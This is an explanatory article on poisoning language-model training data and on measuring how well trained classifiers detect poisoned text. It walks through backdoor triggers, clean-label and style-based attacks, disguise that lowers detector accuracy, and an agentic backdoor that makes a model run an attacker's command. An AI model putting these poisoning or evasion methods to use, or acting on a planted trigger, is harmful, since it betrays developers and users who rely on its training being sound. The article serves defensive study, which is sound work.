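# Detecting poisoned text with a trained classifier, and how disguise lowers its accuracy

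## How a trained detector works and how its accuracy is measured

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the data it learns from. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and many text classifiers, learn from collections of text too large for anyone to read through, and much of that text comes from the open web, where strangers can write. An attacker who gets altered texts into the collection can make the model learn something its developers never intended. Poisoning is older than language models. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006, when the target was software for recognising computer worms. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines a newer route, the comment section under an ordinary web page.

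One defence is to search the texts before training and remove the poisoned ones. This only works if poisoned texts differ in some way from the rest. A trained detector is a classifier that a defender makes for this search by fine-tuning a ready-made language model (training it further) on labelled examples of poisoned and clean text. Its accuracy depends on how much the two kinds of text differ, and attackers try to reduce that difference. Researchers often describe the poison in a new attack as stealthy, but that claim applies only to the detectors they tested.

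### Poison, backdoors and triggers

Suppose a company trains a model to sort restaurant reviews into positive and negative. An attacker supplied 200 of the 20,000 training reviews. All 200 are complaints that contain the phrase "on a grey Tuesday" and are labelled "positive". The model learns to sort ordinary reviews correctly, but it also learns to label reviews containing the phrase as positive, even furious complaints.

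Each of the 200 reviews is a poisoned sample, a training text that an attacker has written or altered so that a model trained on it learns something the attacker wants. The planted behaviour is called a backdoor because it appears only when a certain cue, the trigger, is present in the input. The trigger here is a phrase, but a single word, a sentence structure, a writing style or a topic can also be a trigger. Researchers measure how often the trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted, which they call the attack success rate (ASR). If 90 of 100 new complaints with the phrase come out as positive, the ASR is 90%. Some attackers use no trigger and try to shift the model's answers everywhere, for instance in favour of a brand.

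The wrong labels are a weakness in this attack, because a complaint marked "positive" looks suspicious to anyone who reads it. A more careful attacker plants the phrase in 200 correctly labeled positive reviews. This is called clean-label poison, and any remaining evidence of it is in the text, not the label. According to NIST, clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned samples to work, but they are more realistic because many attackers can supply texts but can't control the labels.

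### Building the detector

To build the training data, the defender uses the known attack method to turn a few thousand clean texts into poisoned samples, then adds a similar number of clean texts. For a fair comparison, the two sets should differ only in the poison. If the poisoned samples are restaurant reviews and the clean ones are news stories, the classifier can score perfectly by learning to recognise restaurant reviews.

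The defender then fine-tunes a language model by adding a new final layer that outputs a score between 0 and 1 and adjusting the model's weights until poisoned examples tend to score high and clean ones low. The defender holds out some of the examples to test the classifier on texts it has never processed. Statisticians use the same procedure to find out whether two collections of data come from the same source. In the version that *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes, they label the two collections 0 and 1, shuffle them together, split them into training and testing parts, train a classifier on the first part and measure its accuracy on the second. Accuracy near 50% means that the classifier could not tell the collections apart, while clearly higher accuracy means that a difference exists.

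Whether a detector's accuracy is clearly better than guessing depends on the size of the test. On 100 held-out texts, half of them poisoned, an accuracy of 55% is one standard deviation above the 50% expected from guessing, which is weak evidence that the detector works. On 10,000 such texts, the same accuracy is ten standard deviations above 50%.

The defender then picks a threshold to turn the score into a decision. A common way is to score held-out clean texts and choose the value that only 1% of them exceed. A lower threshold catches more poison but also discards more clean text. Finally, the defender runs the detector over the real training set, discards every text that scores above the threshold, and trains the model on the rest.

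### What the defender knows

All of this assumes the defender can make poisoned text. Many defenders can't, and how well they can detect it depends heavily on what they know.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) conclude that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack, and that an attacker who violates the assumption gets through. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the altered collection then leaned towards "cat" when a new picture contained a hat. But hats also occur in ordinary photographs, and nothing in the data marks the pasted ones as an attack. Even a model trained on unaltered ImageNet can have a backdoor by most definitions, because adding a tennis ball to a picture can make it answer "tennis ball".

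Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that a detector can fail even if it has the exact statistical distribution of clean data. If it has no information about the poison and the number of possible samples is infinite, some attack exists against which it does no better than a random guess. The number of possible small greyscale images of handwritten digits is finite, but guaranteeing at most 10% error on them would require a training set of at least $10^{942}$ samples. These are worst-case results, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detectors could still work well against particular attacks.

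Knowing the general kind of attack helps a good deal. In *WeDef*, Jin, Wang and Shang (2022) assumed that the attacker had mislabelled the poisoned texts and that the trigger, whatever its form, would not change how an unpoisoned model classifies them. They first built a rough classifier from a few seed words per category, without using the suspect labels, and flagged training texts where its answer disagreed with the label. They then trained a second classifier on the most and least suspicious texts to recognise poison by its wording. The examples for the second classifier are noisy. They calculated that if 5% of the data is poisoned and the rough classifier is right 80% of the time, only about a fifth of the texts initially flagged are poisoned, so they refined this set before using it. Clean-label poison carries correct labels, so it would not produce the disagreement the method depends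 on.

*SAGE* (2026) considers a somewhat better-placed defender, who doesn't know which attack was used but has a small set of examples verified as clean or poisoned. The informed defender knows exactly how the attacker made the poison, and so can produce as many labelled examples as the classifier needs. Some papers use the term "oracle" defender. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), for example, contrasts a "basic" defender, who watches for poison without knowing its mechanism or target, with an "oracle" who knows both.

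The informed defender provides the strictest test of stealth. Extra information can't make the best possible detector worse, since a detector can always ignore it. Pichler and colleagues use this to rank detectors by the information they receive. The weakest has only the trained model and some clean samples. The next also has the training data, the third adds the exact distribution of clean data, and the strongest adds the exact distribution of the poison. An attack that defeats the strongest detector defeats them all, but one that defeats only weaker detectors may have succeeded only because they were looking for the wrong thing.

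Pichler and colleagues also advise anyone designing a detector to give the advantage to the attacker, who can study a published defence and adapt to it. Someone testing a claim of stealth should instead give the advantage to the defender. This makes the test less realistic, because few developers will ever have thousands of examples of the exact poison in their data. An informed detector's success is therefore weak evidence that anybody would catch the attack in practice, but its failure is much stronger evidence that the attack is hard to detect.

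Attack papers often measure something other than detectability when they report stealth. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers and found that researchers used the word in conflicting senses. Some meant that the poison was hard to detect, while others meant that the attacker altered only a small share of the data, that the labels were correct, or that the poisoned model still performed well on ordinary inputs. Fendley and colleagues argue that no single metric is enough even for the stealth of the texts alone, and attackers commonly report scores for properties such as fluency. A fluency score measures how naturally a text reads, but a natural-sounding text can still contain a pattern, such as a repeated sentence opening, that a trained classifier easily detects.

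### Scoring a detector

Four numbers describe how well a detector does. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned samples that it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged samples that really are poisoned. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's accuracy on poisoned text and its accuracy on clean text:

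$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2}$$

If a detector flags 900 of 1,000 poisoned texts and 50 of 1,000 clean ones, its TPR is 90%, its FPR is 5%, its precision is 900 out of 950, or about 95%, and its balanced accuracy is 92.5%. Its ordinary accuracy is also 92.5% because the two groups are equal in size. Ordinary accuracy is misleading when poison is rare. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a detector that never flags anything has an ordinary accuracy of 99% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

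A detector's true positive rate is informative only alongside its false positive rate, since a detector can reach a true positive rate of 100% by flagging everything. Yet Pichler and colleagues found that almost all the defences they examined had been tested only on backdoored models, without counting false alarms on clean ones.

An FPR also applies only to the kind of clean text used in the test. The related problem of deciding whether a person or a language model wrote an essay shows why this matters. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven popular detectors on 91 English essays written by non-native speakers. The average FPR was 61.3%. A different team later built detectors specifically for one standardised exam and reported near-perfect results, with no bias against non-native writers. Schnell considers the results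 compatible because the populations of text were different. Similarly, a poisoned-text detector's FPR on clean restaurant reviews does not establish its FPR on clean legal contracts.

### The accuracy ceiling

Better classifiers and more examples improve a detector up to a point. Where that point lies depends on the texts. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that a clean source produces the text $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that the poisoned source produces it. The total variation distance between the two sources is

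$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

It is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when no text could come from both.

A detector amounts to a list of texts to flag. Every text $x$ on the list adds $Q(x)$ to the TPR and $P(x)$ to the FPR. To make the gap between the two rates as large as possible, the list should contain exactly the texts that are more probable under the poisoned source. The gap is then the sum of $Q(x) - P(x)$ over those texts. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, the surplus on this side equals the deficit on the other, so the gap is half of the total difference, which is TV. Balanced accuracy is one half plus half the gap. Therefore

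$$\text{best balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{TV}}{2}$$

Schnell derives the same result by adding up the errors that even a perfect detector must make, and notes that it is a standard identity of statistical decision theory. No classifier, however large, can do better, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to avoid those errors.

Suppose one stock phrase appears in 95% of poisoned texts and 1% of clean ones, and the texts are otherwise alike. Then TV is 0.94, and the formula gives a best balanced accuracy of 97%. A detector achieves this by flagging every text that contains the phrase.

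Now the attacker uses stylistic disguise, rewriting the added content so that its wording, tone and fluency match clean text. The attacker drops the phrase from most of the samples and uses a more common one in the others, so the feature now appears in 30% of poisoned texts and 20% of clean ones. TV falls to 0.10. Flagging every text with the feature gives a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 20%, for a balanced accuracy of 55%. The only other rules are to flag everything or nothing, which both give 50%, and to flag only the texts without the feature, which gives 45%.

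Real texts have many features, which favours the defender because a large classifier can combine many weak clues. If ten features each appear independently in 30% of poisoned texts and 20% of clean ones, flagging texts with at least three of them gives a balanced accuracy of about 65%. With a hundred such features and a suitably higher threshold, balanced accuracy is about 88%. An attacker who hides only one habit therefore achieves little. Attackers can also adjust the placement of the added content, meaning where it sits in a document and what surrounds it.

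Nobody can calculate TV for real prose, because that would require the full list of probabilities, but a trained detector can provide a lower bound. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, developed methods for deriving such bounds from a classifier's output. Roughly, a balanced accuracy of 55% on a large test implies a TV of at least about 0.10. The true TV could be much greater, and a better classifier might reveal more of the difference. A detector's success therefore shows that the texts differ, but it can fail either because the texts are alike or because the classifier was too weak or had too few examples.

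### One text or a whole dataset

When the total variation distance (TV) between poisoned and clean text is 0.10, a defender has too little evidence to single out any one text as poisoned. Suppose half the texts in a collection are poisoned and the defender checks one for the telltale feature. If the text has the feature, the chance that it is poisoned is 60%. If it doesn't, the chance is 47%.

But suppose a supplier delivers 1,000 texts, all of them poisoned. In 1,000 clean texts the feature would appear about 200 times, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}$, or roughly 12.6. In this batch it appears about 300 times, an excess of about eight standard deviations, which chance practically never produces. The defender can be sure that the batch as a whole differs from clean text, but still can't tell much about any single text in it.

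Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, trace this calculation to a classroom story by the statistician John Tukey. In the story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would give 12.5 on average. The same calculation exposes the batch of 1,000: subtract the expected count from the observed count, then divide by the standard deviation.

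*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) cites a result that reliable detection takes on the order of $1/\text{TV}^2$ independent samples, where TV is the total variation distance. At a TV of 0.10, a defender therefore needs on the order of a hundred texts. In the example, 100 poisoned texts would show an excess of 2.5 standard deviations. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) makes a similar argument about machine-written text, that two sources too similar to tell apart from one sentence can be told apart with more sentences.

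This works when the suspect texts arrive together, but poison usually arrives mixed with clean data, which dilutes the excess. If the 1,000 poisoned texts are mixed with 99,000 clean ones, the feature appears about 20,100 times where 20,000 are expected, and the standard deviation grows to 126. The excess is then only 0.8 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Sorting the data by website, author or date before counting can make the excess detectable again if the attacker's texts share one of these.

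The statistician Ingster derived a formula for how strong a rare signal must be before anyone can detect its presence in a mixture. Donoho and Jin restate it and show that a refined version of Tukey's count succeeds wherever detection is possible under the formula, without advance knowledge of how rare or strong the signal is. In part of that range, the signal's presence is detectable although nobody can identify the individual cases. The formula assumes that every item has a score, with clean scores following a standard bell curve and the rare ones following the same curve shifted upwards. For 250 poisoned texts in a million, the boundary is a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations, which corresponds to a best balanced accuracy of roughly 80% on single texts. This is only a rough guide, because the formula is strictly valid only as the number of texts grows without limit. It suggests that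 if an attacker uses few poisoned texts and disguises them well enough to keep a detector clearly below 80%, someone studying the whole undivided dataset may also fail to detect the poison. Pichler and colleagues give a firm bound for still smaller numbers of poisoned texts. With about five poisoned samples and a TV of 0.10, even a detector that has both distributions will be wrong at least a quarter of the time about whether the dataset contains any poison, however large the dataset is.

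An excess of eight standard deviations proves that the batch differs from the clean reference, but not that it is poisoned, because the supplier's writers may use the phrase unusually often. The 20% figure therefore has to come from comparable text.

### Rare poison and false alarms

Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. When poison is this rare, even a good detector can flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones. Suppose the detector that flags the undisguised phrase, with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, is run over a million documents of which 250 are poisoned. It would flag about 238 poisoned documents and about 10,000 clean ones.

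| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 238 | 12 | 250 |
| Clean | 9,998 | 989,752 | 999,750 |
| All | 10,236 | 989,764 | 1,000,000 |

The detector raises about 10,000 false alarms, and its precision is near 2.3%. On a test set with equal numbers of poisoned and clean texts, the same detector has a precision of 99%. The difference is due to the base rate, the share of poisoned texts among those it examines. Schnell describes a similar case, an essay detector that is right 95% of the time on both human-written and machine-written essays. If half the essays are machine-written, 95% of its flags are correct, but if only one in a hundred is, about 16% are correct.

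For even half of its flags in the million documents to be correct, the detector would need an FPR of about 0.024%, or one false alarm in about 4,200 clean documents. Confirming a rate that low takes tens of thousands of clean test documents, so an FPR measured on a few hundred can't show that a detector meets this requirement.

The harm from low precision depends on what happens to the flagged documents. If people have to review them, they will read about 42 clean documents for every poisoned one. If the filter simply discards them, the developer loses 1% of the clean data, a small loss, and removes 95% of the poison. An attacker would then have to plant about 5,000 documents for 250 to survive. But if disguise means that the feature appears in 30% of poisoned documents and 20% of clean ones, discarding is no longer worthwhile, because the filter would throw away about 200,000 clean documents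 to remove 75 of the 250 poisoned ones.

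## Inserted words, inserted sentences and rewritten syntax

The simplest way to plant a trigger is to insert a word into an existing text. An attacker can also insert a whole sentence, or rewrite the text so that its syntax is the trigger. In one syntactic attack on film reviews, "a fun ride" became "when you go, it's a fun ride". The model learns to respond to the pattern of a subordinate clause, a comma and then a main clause, regardless of the words. An inserted word often looks out of place, and an inserted sentence may be fluent but off topic, while a rewritten sentence may have no word that looks wrong.

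### Degrees of disguise

A direct test of how disguise affects detection would disguise one kind of poison to several degrees and train the same detector on each version. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) reports a similar test with people instead of a classifier. Each of 34 students looked through five texts for the one that contained a trigger. For one backdoored model, 33 students found the trigger when it was an inserted sentence, and 15 found it after the researchers rewrote the sentence to fit its surroundings. For a second model, eight found the rewritten trigger, while guessing would produce about seven correct answers. The rewriting hardly reduced the attack's success.

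A classifier trained on thousands of examples may pick up regularities that a student misses. *RAGuard* (2026) tested a classifier on poisoned documents that a chatbot looks up before it answers, not on poisoned training data. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model widely used for classification, on documents labelled as genuine or poisoned. It caught 23% of the poisoned documents in a collection called NQ, where many were subtle rewrites of genuine ones, and 49% in BEIR, a more varied collection.

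The classifier was about equally poor at separating poisoned from genuine text on NQ and BEIR but flagged more documents on BEIR, although *RAGuard* suggests that the BEIR poison was easier to separate. The chance that a random poisoned document scored higher than a random genuine one was 69% in both collections. If the test sets held equal numbers of genuine and poisoned documents, as the reported figures imply, the false positive rate was about 4% on NQ and 26% on BEIR, and balanced accuracy was 59% and 61%, respectively.

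Labelled examples also help less when the clean text differs from the clean text in training. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, trained BERT classifiers to find search passages into which they had inserted keywords, whole search queries or unrelated sentences. The classifiers often missed the insertions, especially in collections whose topics and styles differed from those in training. Even the narrower task of finding inserted sentences taken from a collection of hateful text was difficult. Tamber and Lin also describe another team's earlier classifiers, which worked only against the manipulations they were trained on.

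### Training a detector on suspicious labels

In 2022, Jin and colleagues tried to build one detector for word, sentence and syntactic triggers. They argued that a model must be able to recognise all three kinds, because otherwise the triggers could not mislead it. A BERT classifier should therefore be able to find them without the kind being specified in advance.

WeDef, the method of Jin and colleagues, starts by flagging every text whose label differs from the prediction of a rough classifier, which the defender builds from a few seed words or just the category names. If 500 of 10,000 reviews are poisoned and the classifier is right 80% of the time, it flags 400 of the poisoned reviews, because their labels are wrong and differ from every correct prediction. It also flags 1,900 clean reviews, the 20% of 9,500 that it gets wrong. Poisoned reviews therefore make up 17.4% of the 2,300 flagged.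 Jin and colleagues give this figure as 20% because they multiply the 5% poison rate by four, the ratio of right to wrong predictions, which is an accurate shortcut when poison is very rare. The other 100 poisoned reviews make up 1.3% of the 7,700 unflagged.

WeDef next tries to unflag some of the clean texts it flagged by mistake. It trains a second, deliberately simple classifier on the unflagged texts and applies it to the flagged ones. If its prediction matches a text's label, WeDef moves that text back to the unflagged group. Jin and colleagues did this twice, because further rounds changed almost nothing.

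The texts that remain flagged become the "poisoned" examples for the actual detector, and WeDef draws twice as many "clean" examples from the texts that the first step left unflagged. Most of the "poisoned" examples are clean, but training can still work. At the rates above, 1,000 flagged reviews contain 174 poisoned ones and 2,000 unflagged reviews contain 26. A review with the trigger is therefore labeled "poisoned" 87% of the time, and a clean review only 30% of the time. A classifier that learns the more likely label for each kind of text will get both right.

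A classifier can also memorise the wrong labels of individual texts. To avoid this, Jin and colleagues divided the examples into five parts and relabelled each part with a detector trained on the other four. They then trained the final model on the texts that the detector classified as clean.

The tests of WeDef used IMDb (45,000 film reviews), SST-2 (6,919 shorter texts from film reviews) and AG News (120,000 news items). The word triggers were fairly common words, such as "young" and "director" for IMDb. The sentence triggers were fluent remarks such as "thank you for reading". Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so natural prose has a low value. Trigger sentences with average perplexities of 10,122, 210 and 4 all gave an ASR of at least 99.9%, so making them more fluent did not weaken the attack.

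The table shows results for the version of WeDef that started from category names. The TPR and FPR are calculated from the size of each filtered dataset and the share of poison left in it. ONION is an older defence that looks for unnatural wording.

| Trigger | Texts | WeDef TPR | WeDef FPR | ASR, no defence | ASR after ONION | ASR after WeDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | IMDb | 94.0% | 19.3% | 100% | 25.2% | 20.3% |
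| Word | SST-2 | 96.5% | 12.5% | 90.6% | 27.7% | 6.9% |
| Word | AG News | 99.5% | 17.5% | 99.3% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Sentence | IMDb | 100% | 19.6% | 100% | 99.5% | 19.7% |
| Sentence | SST-2 | 99.2% | 13.6% | 99.9% | 83.5% | 8.5% |
| Sentence | AG News | 98.8% | 18.8% | 100% | 97.9% | 4.8% |
| Syntax | IMDb | 79.8% | 5.9% | 99.7% | 94.0% | 15.1% |
| Syntax | SST-2 | 78.5% | about 0% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 17.2% |
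| Syntax | AG News | 83.5% | 2.0% | 99.8% | 94.7% | 9.8% |

Even a model trained with all the poison removed had an ASR of 3% to 17%, because some of its ordinary mistakes on triggered texts matched the attacker's answer. WeDef brought the ASR close to that level in most tests. It discarded up to a fifth of the clean text, but the final models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

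The TPR is clearly lower for syntactic triggers, but the FPR is lower too, and balanced accuracy is between 87% and 93% for all three kinds. WeDef discarded between 16% and 24% of the data in every test, although the attacker had poisoned 5% of it in the word and sentence tests and 20% in the syntactic tests. In the syntactic test on SST-2, it discarded fewer texts than the attacker had rewritten, so it could not have caught them all. The higher poison rate also made the syntactic test easier in one respect, because half of the texts first flagged would be poisoned, compared with 17.4% at the lower rate. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can find rewritten syntax, but it does not reliably measure how much harder that is than finding inserted words.

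Catching most of the poison did not always stop the attack. The version of WeDef that started from two seed words per category caught about 96% of the sentence-trigger poison in AG News, but it missed roughly 255 poisoned texts, and the ASR was still 89%. The version in the table missed about 74, and the ASR fell below 5%.

### Filters for unnatural wording

ONION removes each word of a text in turn and measures how the perplexity changes. If the perplexity falls sharply without a word, ONION deletes that word. This works well on stray words, but every word in a fluent inserted sentence fits its neighbours, so removing any one of them doesn't cause such a fall. Rewritten syntax has no stray word to remove either. In the AG News tests, ONION cut the ASR of word triggers from 99% to 5%, but the ASR was still 98% for sentence triggers and 95% for syntactic triggers.

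Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ParaFuzz*, found the same weakness when they counted detected texts. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision and TPR and are 100% for a perfect detector. ONION scored 94.2% on a word trigger in IMDb reviews and 10.2% on a syntactic trigger in AG News, where it caught 11 of 200 rewritten items and raised 5 false alarms. The difference between reviews and news could explain part of the gap, but the ASR figures above show a similar gap within AG News alone.

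ParaFuzz, the detector that Yan and colleagues proposed, examines texts sent to a finished model. It uses ChatGPT to paraphrase each text and checks whether the suspect model's answer changes. The model should give the same answer for a clean review after rewording, but its answer for a poisoned review should change to the correct one if the rewording removes the trigger. When simply told to paraphrase, ChatGPT often replaced a few words and kept the sentence structure, so Yan and colleagues used an automated search to find instructions that changed more. ParaFuzz scored 93.4% on the word trigger and 77.6% on the syntactic one, where it caught 132 of the 200 poisoned texts with eight false alarms. It needs no examples of the real poison, but it can't clean a dataset before training because it needs a model that already has the backdoor.

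Developers who prepare web text for language models may not use a perplexity filter. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compares how much poisoned and clean text survives the usual quality filters. After a series of individual filters, the survival rate of reviews with a rare-word trigger was 3.4 percentage points lower than that of clean reviews. The whole difference came from a perplexity filter that published data pipelines leave out, and in three complete text pipelines both kinds of review survived at the same rate. A learned quality classifier did worse with text from Poison Fountain, an anti-AI poisoning project. It rated 42.6% of that text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages.

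Attack papers also report fluency scores such as perplexity as evidence of stealth. In *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), inserted triggers raised perplexity and the number of grammatical errors, while paraphrased poison read more like human writing. The paraphrased poison would probably pass ONION. Syntactic triggers also pass ONION, but WeDef caught about four-fifths of them.

### Can a detector learn whatever the victim learns?

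WeDef's success fits a broader argument that if the attacked model can learn a trigger, a detector can learn it too. Part of this is easy to prove, because the attacked model can serve as a detector. In the IMDb test with sentence triggers, the undefended model labeled every negative review that contained a trigger as positive. It classified about 84% of ordinary reviews correctly, so it presumably labeled about 16% of clean negative ones as positive. If a positive label counts as a flag, the model's TPR on negative reviews is 100% and its FPR is about 16%, for a balanced accuracy of 92%. By the accuracy formula in the previous section, triggered and clean negative reviews must then differ by a total variation distance of at least 0.84.

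If a backdoor works reliably, and only on triggered inputs, then some classifier can recognise those inputs. But to clean the training data, a defender has to find that classifier before the attack succeeds and also recognise the poisoned training texts, which may differ from the triggered inputs.

Training the classifier requires labelled poison or a substitute for it. In a mislabelled dataset, the attacker's wrong labels serve as the substitute. They show the victim which texts to treat differently, and WeDef starts from them. Without either, a defender can only look for unusual texts. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests three anomaly detectors, which learn what normal text looks like, on poison written as ordinary, on-topic questions and answers. Most configurations found none of it, and the best had an F1 score of 37.8%.

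The argument also assumes that the cue is rare in clean text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a cue that is not rare, any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a developer at that company might type on an ordinary day. They trained language models from scratch to work as agents, programs that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, their largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with such a path, compared with 10.5% of prompts with a string of odd symbols that never occurs in normal text. The comparison somewhat favors the path, because it was part of the user's own request, while the researchers hid the odd string in material attached to an unrelated task.

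A common cue should weaken an attack that depends on wrong labels, because every clean review containing "young" has a correct label that contradicts the attacker's. But ordinary documents that mention the file path don't establish which command should follow it, so they don't contradict the poison. A detector that flagged every such path would produce many false alarms.

Hu and colleagues argue that their poison gives filters little to detect because it states the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change, but they did not train a detector to test this. Every poisoned document pairs the path with a command that fetches a script from the same web address. This combination is rare, even though the path is not, so a defender who knew about it could search for it. Such a search would not catch all poison, as Hu and colleagues also cite another team's attack in which the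 trigger need not appear explicitly in the training text.

The argument has less force when there is no single trigger to learn. *Train in Vain* (2026) describes a way to poison collections of code that leaves the code working but is meant to harm models trained on it without permission. The researchers fine-tuned CodeBERT, a version of BERT for code, on 100,000 examples, half of them poisoned, and tested it on another 32,000. They found no useful threshold, because settings that caught more poison also flagged more clean code, up to all of it. They attribute this to the way the attack varies its additions and where it inserts them, and they do not claim that the poison is undetectable in principle. Many different additions can harm a model even if the model never learns to recognise any one of them, so CodeBERT's failure is consistent with the argument about triggers. But it shows that a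 detector can fail even when trained on plenty of labelled poison. Similarly, Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier to sort samples into clean text and four kinds of poison, and it was right 40% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.

### When the labels are correct

WeDef relies on poisoned texts having wrong labels, which clean-label poison does not have. Suppose the 500 poisoned reviews in the earlier example are all positive reviews labelled "positive". The rough classifier, still right 80% of the time, now disagrees with the labels of only 100 of them, and with those of 1,900 clean reviews, as before. The flagged group is then 5% poisoned, as are the unflagged group and the whole dataset. Because the trigger is equally common in both groups, a detector trained to tell them apart would learn which reviews are hard to classify instead of learning the trigger. Jin and colleagues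 accept that their method does not work against such attacks.

The trigger is still in the text, however, and a defender who can produce labelled examples of the poison can find it without relying on wrong labels. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) studied clean-label attacks and had seven people judge each sample. An attack that inserts a fixed sentence was effective but easy for people to spot. The least noticeable attack paraphrased the text without giving it any particular style, and its ASR was extremely low.

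## Writing style as the trigger

A backdoor's trigger can be a text's style instead of a particular word or sentence structure. For example, an attacker can rewrite whole training samples in biblical English so that the trained model gives the attacker's answer when a new text has the same style. Film reviews in biblical English are easy to notice, so in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* Wencong You and Daniel Lowd tried a subtler trigger. Their clean-label attack, AttrBkd, uses a single attribute of a style, such as slang or old-fashioned diction.

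Using slang, a language model rewrote a film review that called its subject a "routine, harmless diversion and little else" as "It's just a chill, low-key distraction and that's about it". Rewritten in a complete tweet style, the same review ended in two hashtags. A reader can spot hashtags, or a "behold" in biblical prose, as easily as a sentence repeated across reviews. The slang version has no such marker, and other reviews rewritten with slang need not share its words or syntax. Clean reviews also contain some slang, so the evidence of poisoning is mostly how common the slang is.

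The researchers paired each of five existing attacks with a version of AttrBkd that used one attribute typical of that attack's poison. One of the existing attacks inserts a fixed sentence, and another imposes a set syntax. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) introduced the other three, in which a language model rewrites texts as biblical prose, as tweets or in no particular style. The main comparison used SST-2, a collection of short film-review texts, with about 350 poisoned samples added to 6,920 clean ones. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the type of model under attack and could choose the most effective samples.

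### What readers noticed

Seven students, all adult native speakers of English, judged the samples for $18 an hour. They first labelled 220 reviews (20 from each of the ten attacks and 20 clean ones) as positive, negative or unclear. They then compared 20 clean reviews with ten rewritten versions of each and rated from 1 to 5 how well the rewrites preserved meaning, grammar and style. In the last task, each page showed ten clean reviews and ten poisoned ones, one from each attack, and the students picked the reviews that stood out. By then they had seen hundreds of poisoned reviews and worked through a trial with explanations.

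The attack invisibility rate (AIR) is the share of poisoned samples that the readers missed, or 100% minus their true positive rate. Seven students each judged 20 samples per attack, so each figure is based on 140 votes.

| Existing attack | Its ASR | Its AIR | ASR with one attribute | AIR with one attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 95.7% | 22.1% | 72.0% | 72.1% |
| Set syntax | 80.6% | 37.9% | 99.8% | 64.3% |
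| Biblical style | 99.6% | 36.4% | 99.7% | 45.0% |
| Tweet style | 95.9% | 54.3% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| Plain paraphrase | 10.9% | 93.6% | 83.3% | 76.4% |

An AIR should be compared with the share of clean reviews that the students passed as clean, because a reader who flags nothing gives every attack an AIR of 100%. The paper plots that share as a dashed line but gives no number, so the students' balanced accuracy is unknown, though the AIR sets an upper limit on it. If they never flagged a clean review, their balanced accuracy was 89% on the fixed sentence, 64% on the attribute that replaced it and 53% on plain paraphrase. Otherwise it was lower.

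Using one attribute raised the AIR by an average of 15.6 percentage points. Most of that comes from the fixed sentence, where the gain was 50 points, and the set syntax, where it was 26. The attribute that replaced the fixed sentence was an emphasis on 3D visuals, which is closer to a topic than a style. The gains for the biblical and tweet styles were 9 and 10 points, which is less than two standard deviations even if the votes are treated as independent, and they weren't independent because the same seven people judged the same 20 samples.

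The page layout may also have made the subtler attacks harder to spot. A slangy review looks less odd next to one in biblical style, and no page held two samples of the same poison. Someone checking a real dataset could read dozens of samples from one attacker and begin to notice their shared style. But many paid annotators would probably do worse than these students. When You and colleagues tested workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing service in 2023, the workers barely beat chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, even on clean text.

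Plain paraphrase, the least visible attack, had a very low ASR. The researchers attribute this to how closely its samples resemble clean text, which leaves the model almost nothing to learn from them. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study of backdoor stealth whose measures include pixel comparisons, advises against calling such a result a successful stealthy attack without qualification. Adding a little style to the paraphrase, however, in the form of a "conversational and engaging tone", raised the ASR from 10.9% to 83.3% and lowered the AIR from 93.6% to 76.4%. Among the five versions of AttrBkd, the two that readers missed most often also had the lowest ASRs.

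The human study used only poison written by the language model Llama 3, whose rewrites had a stronger style than those of the other three models. The researchers expect that it may take more of the other models' subtler poison to achieve a high ASR. The most effective poison and the least noticeable poison may therefore come from different models.

### Automatic scores

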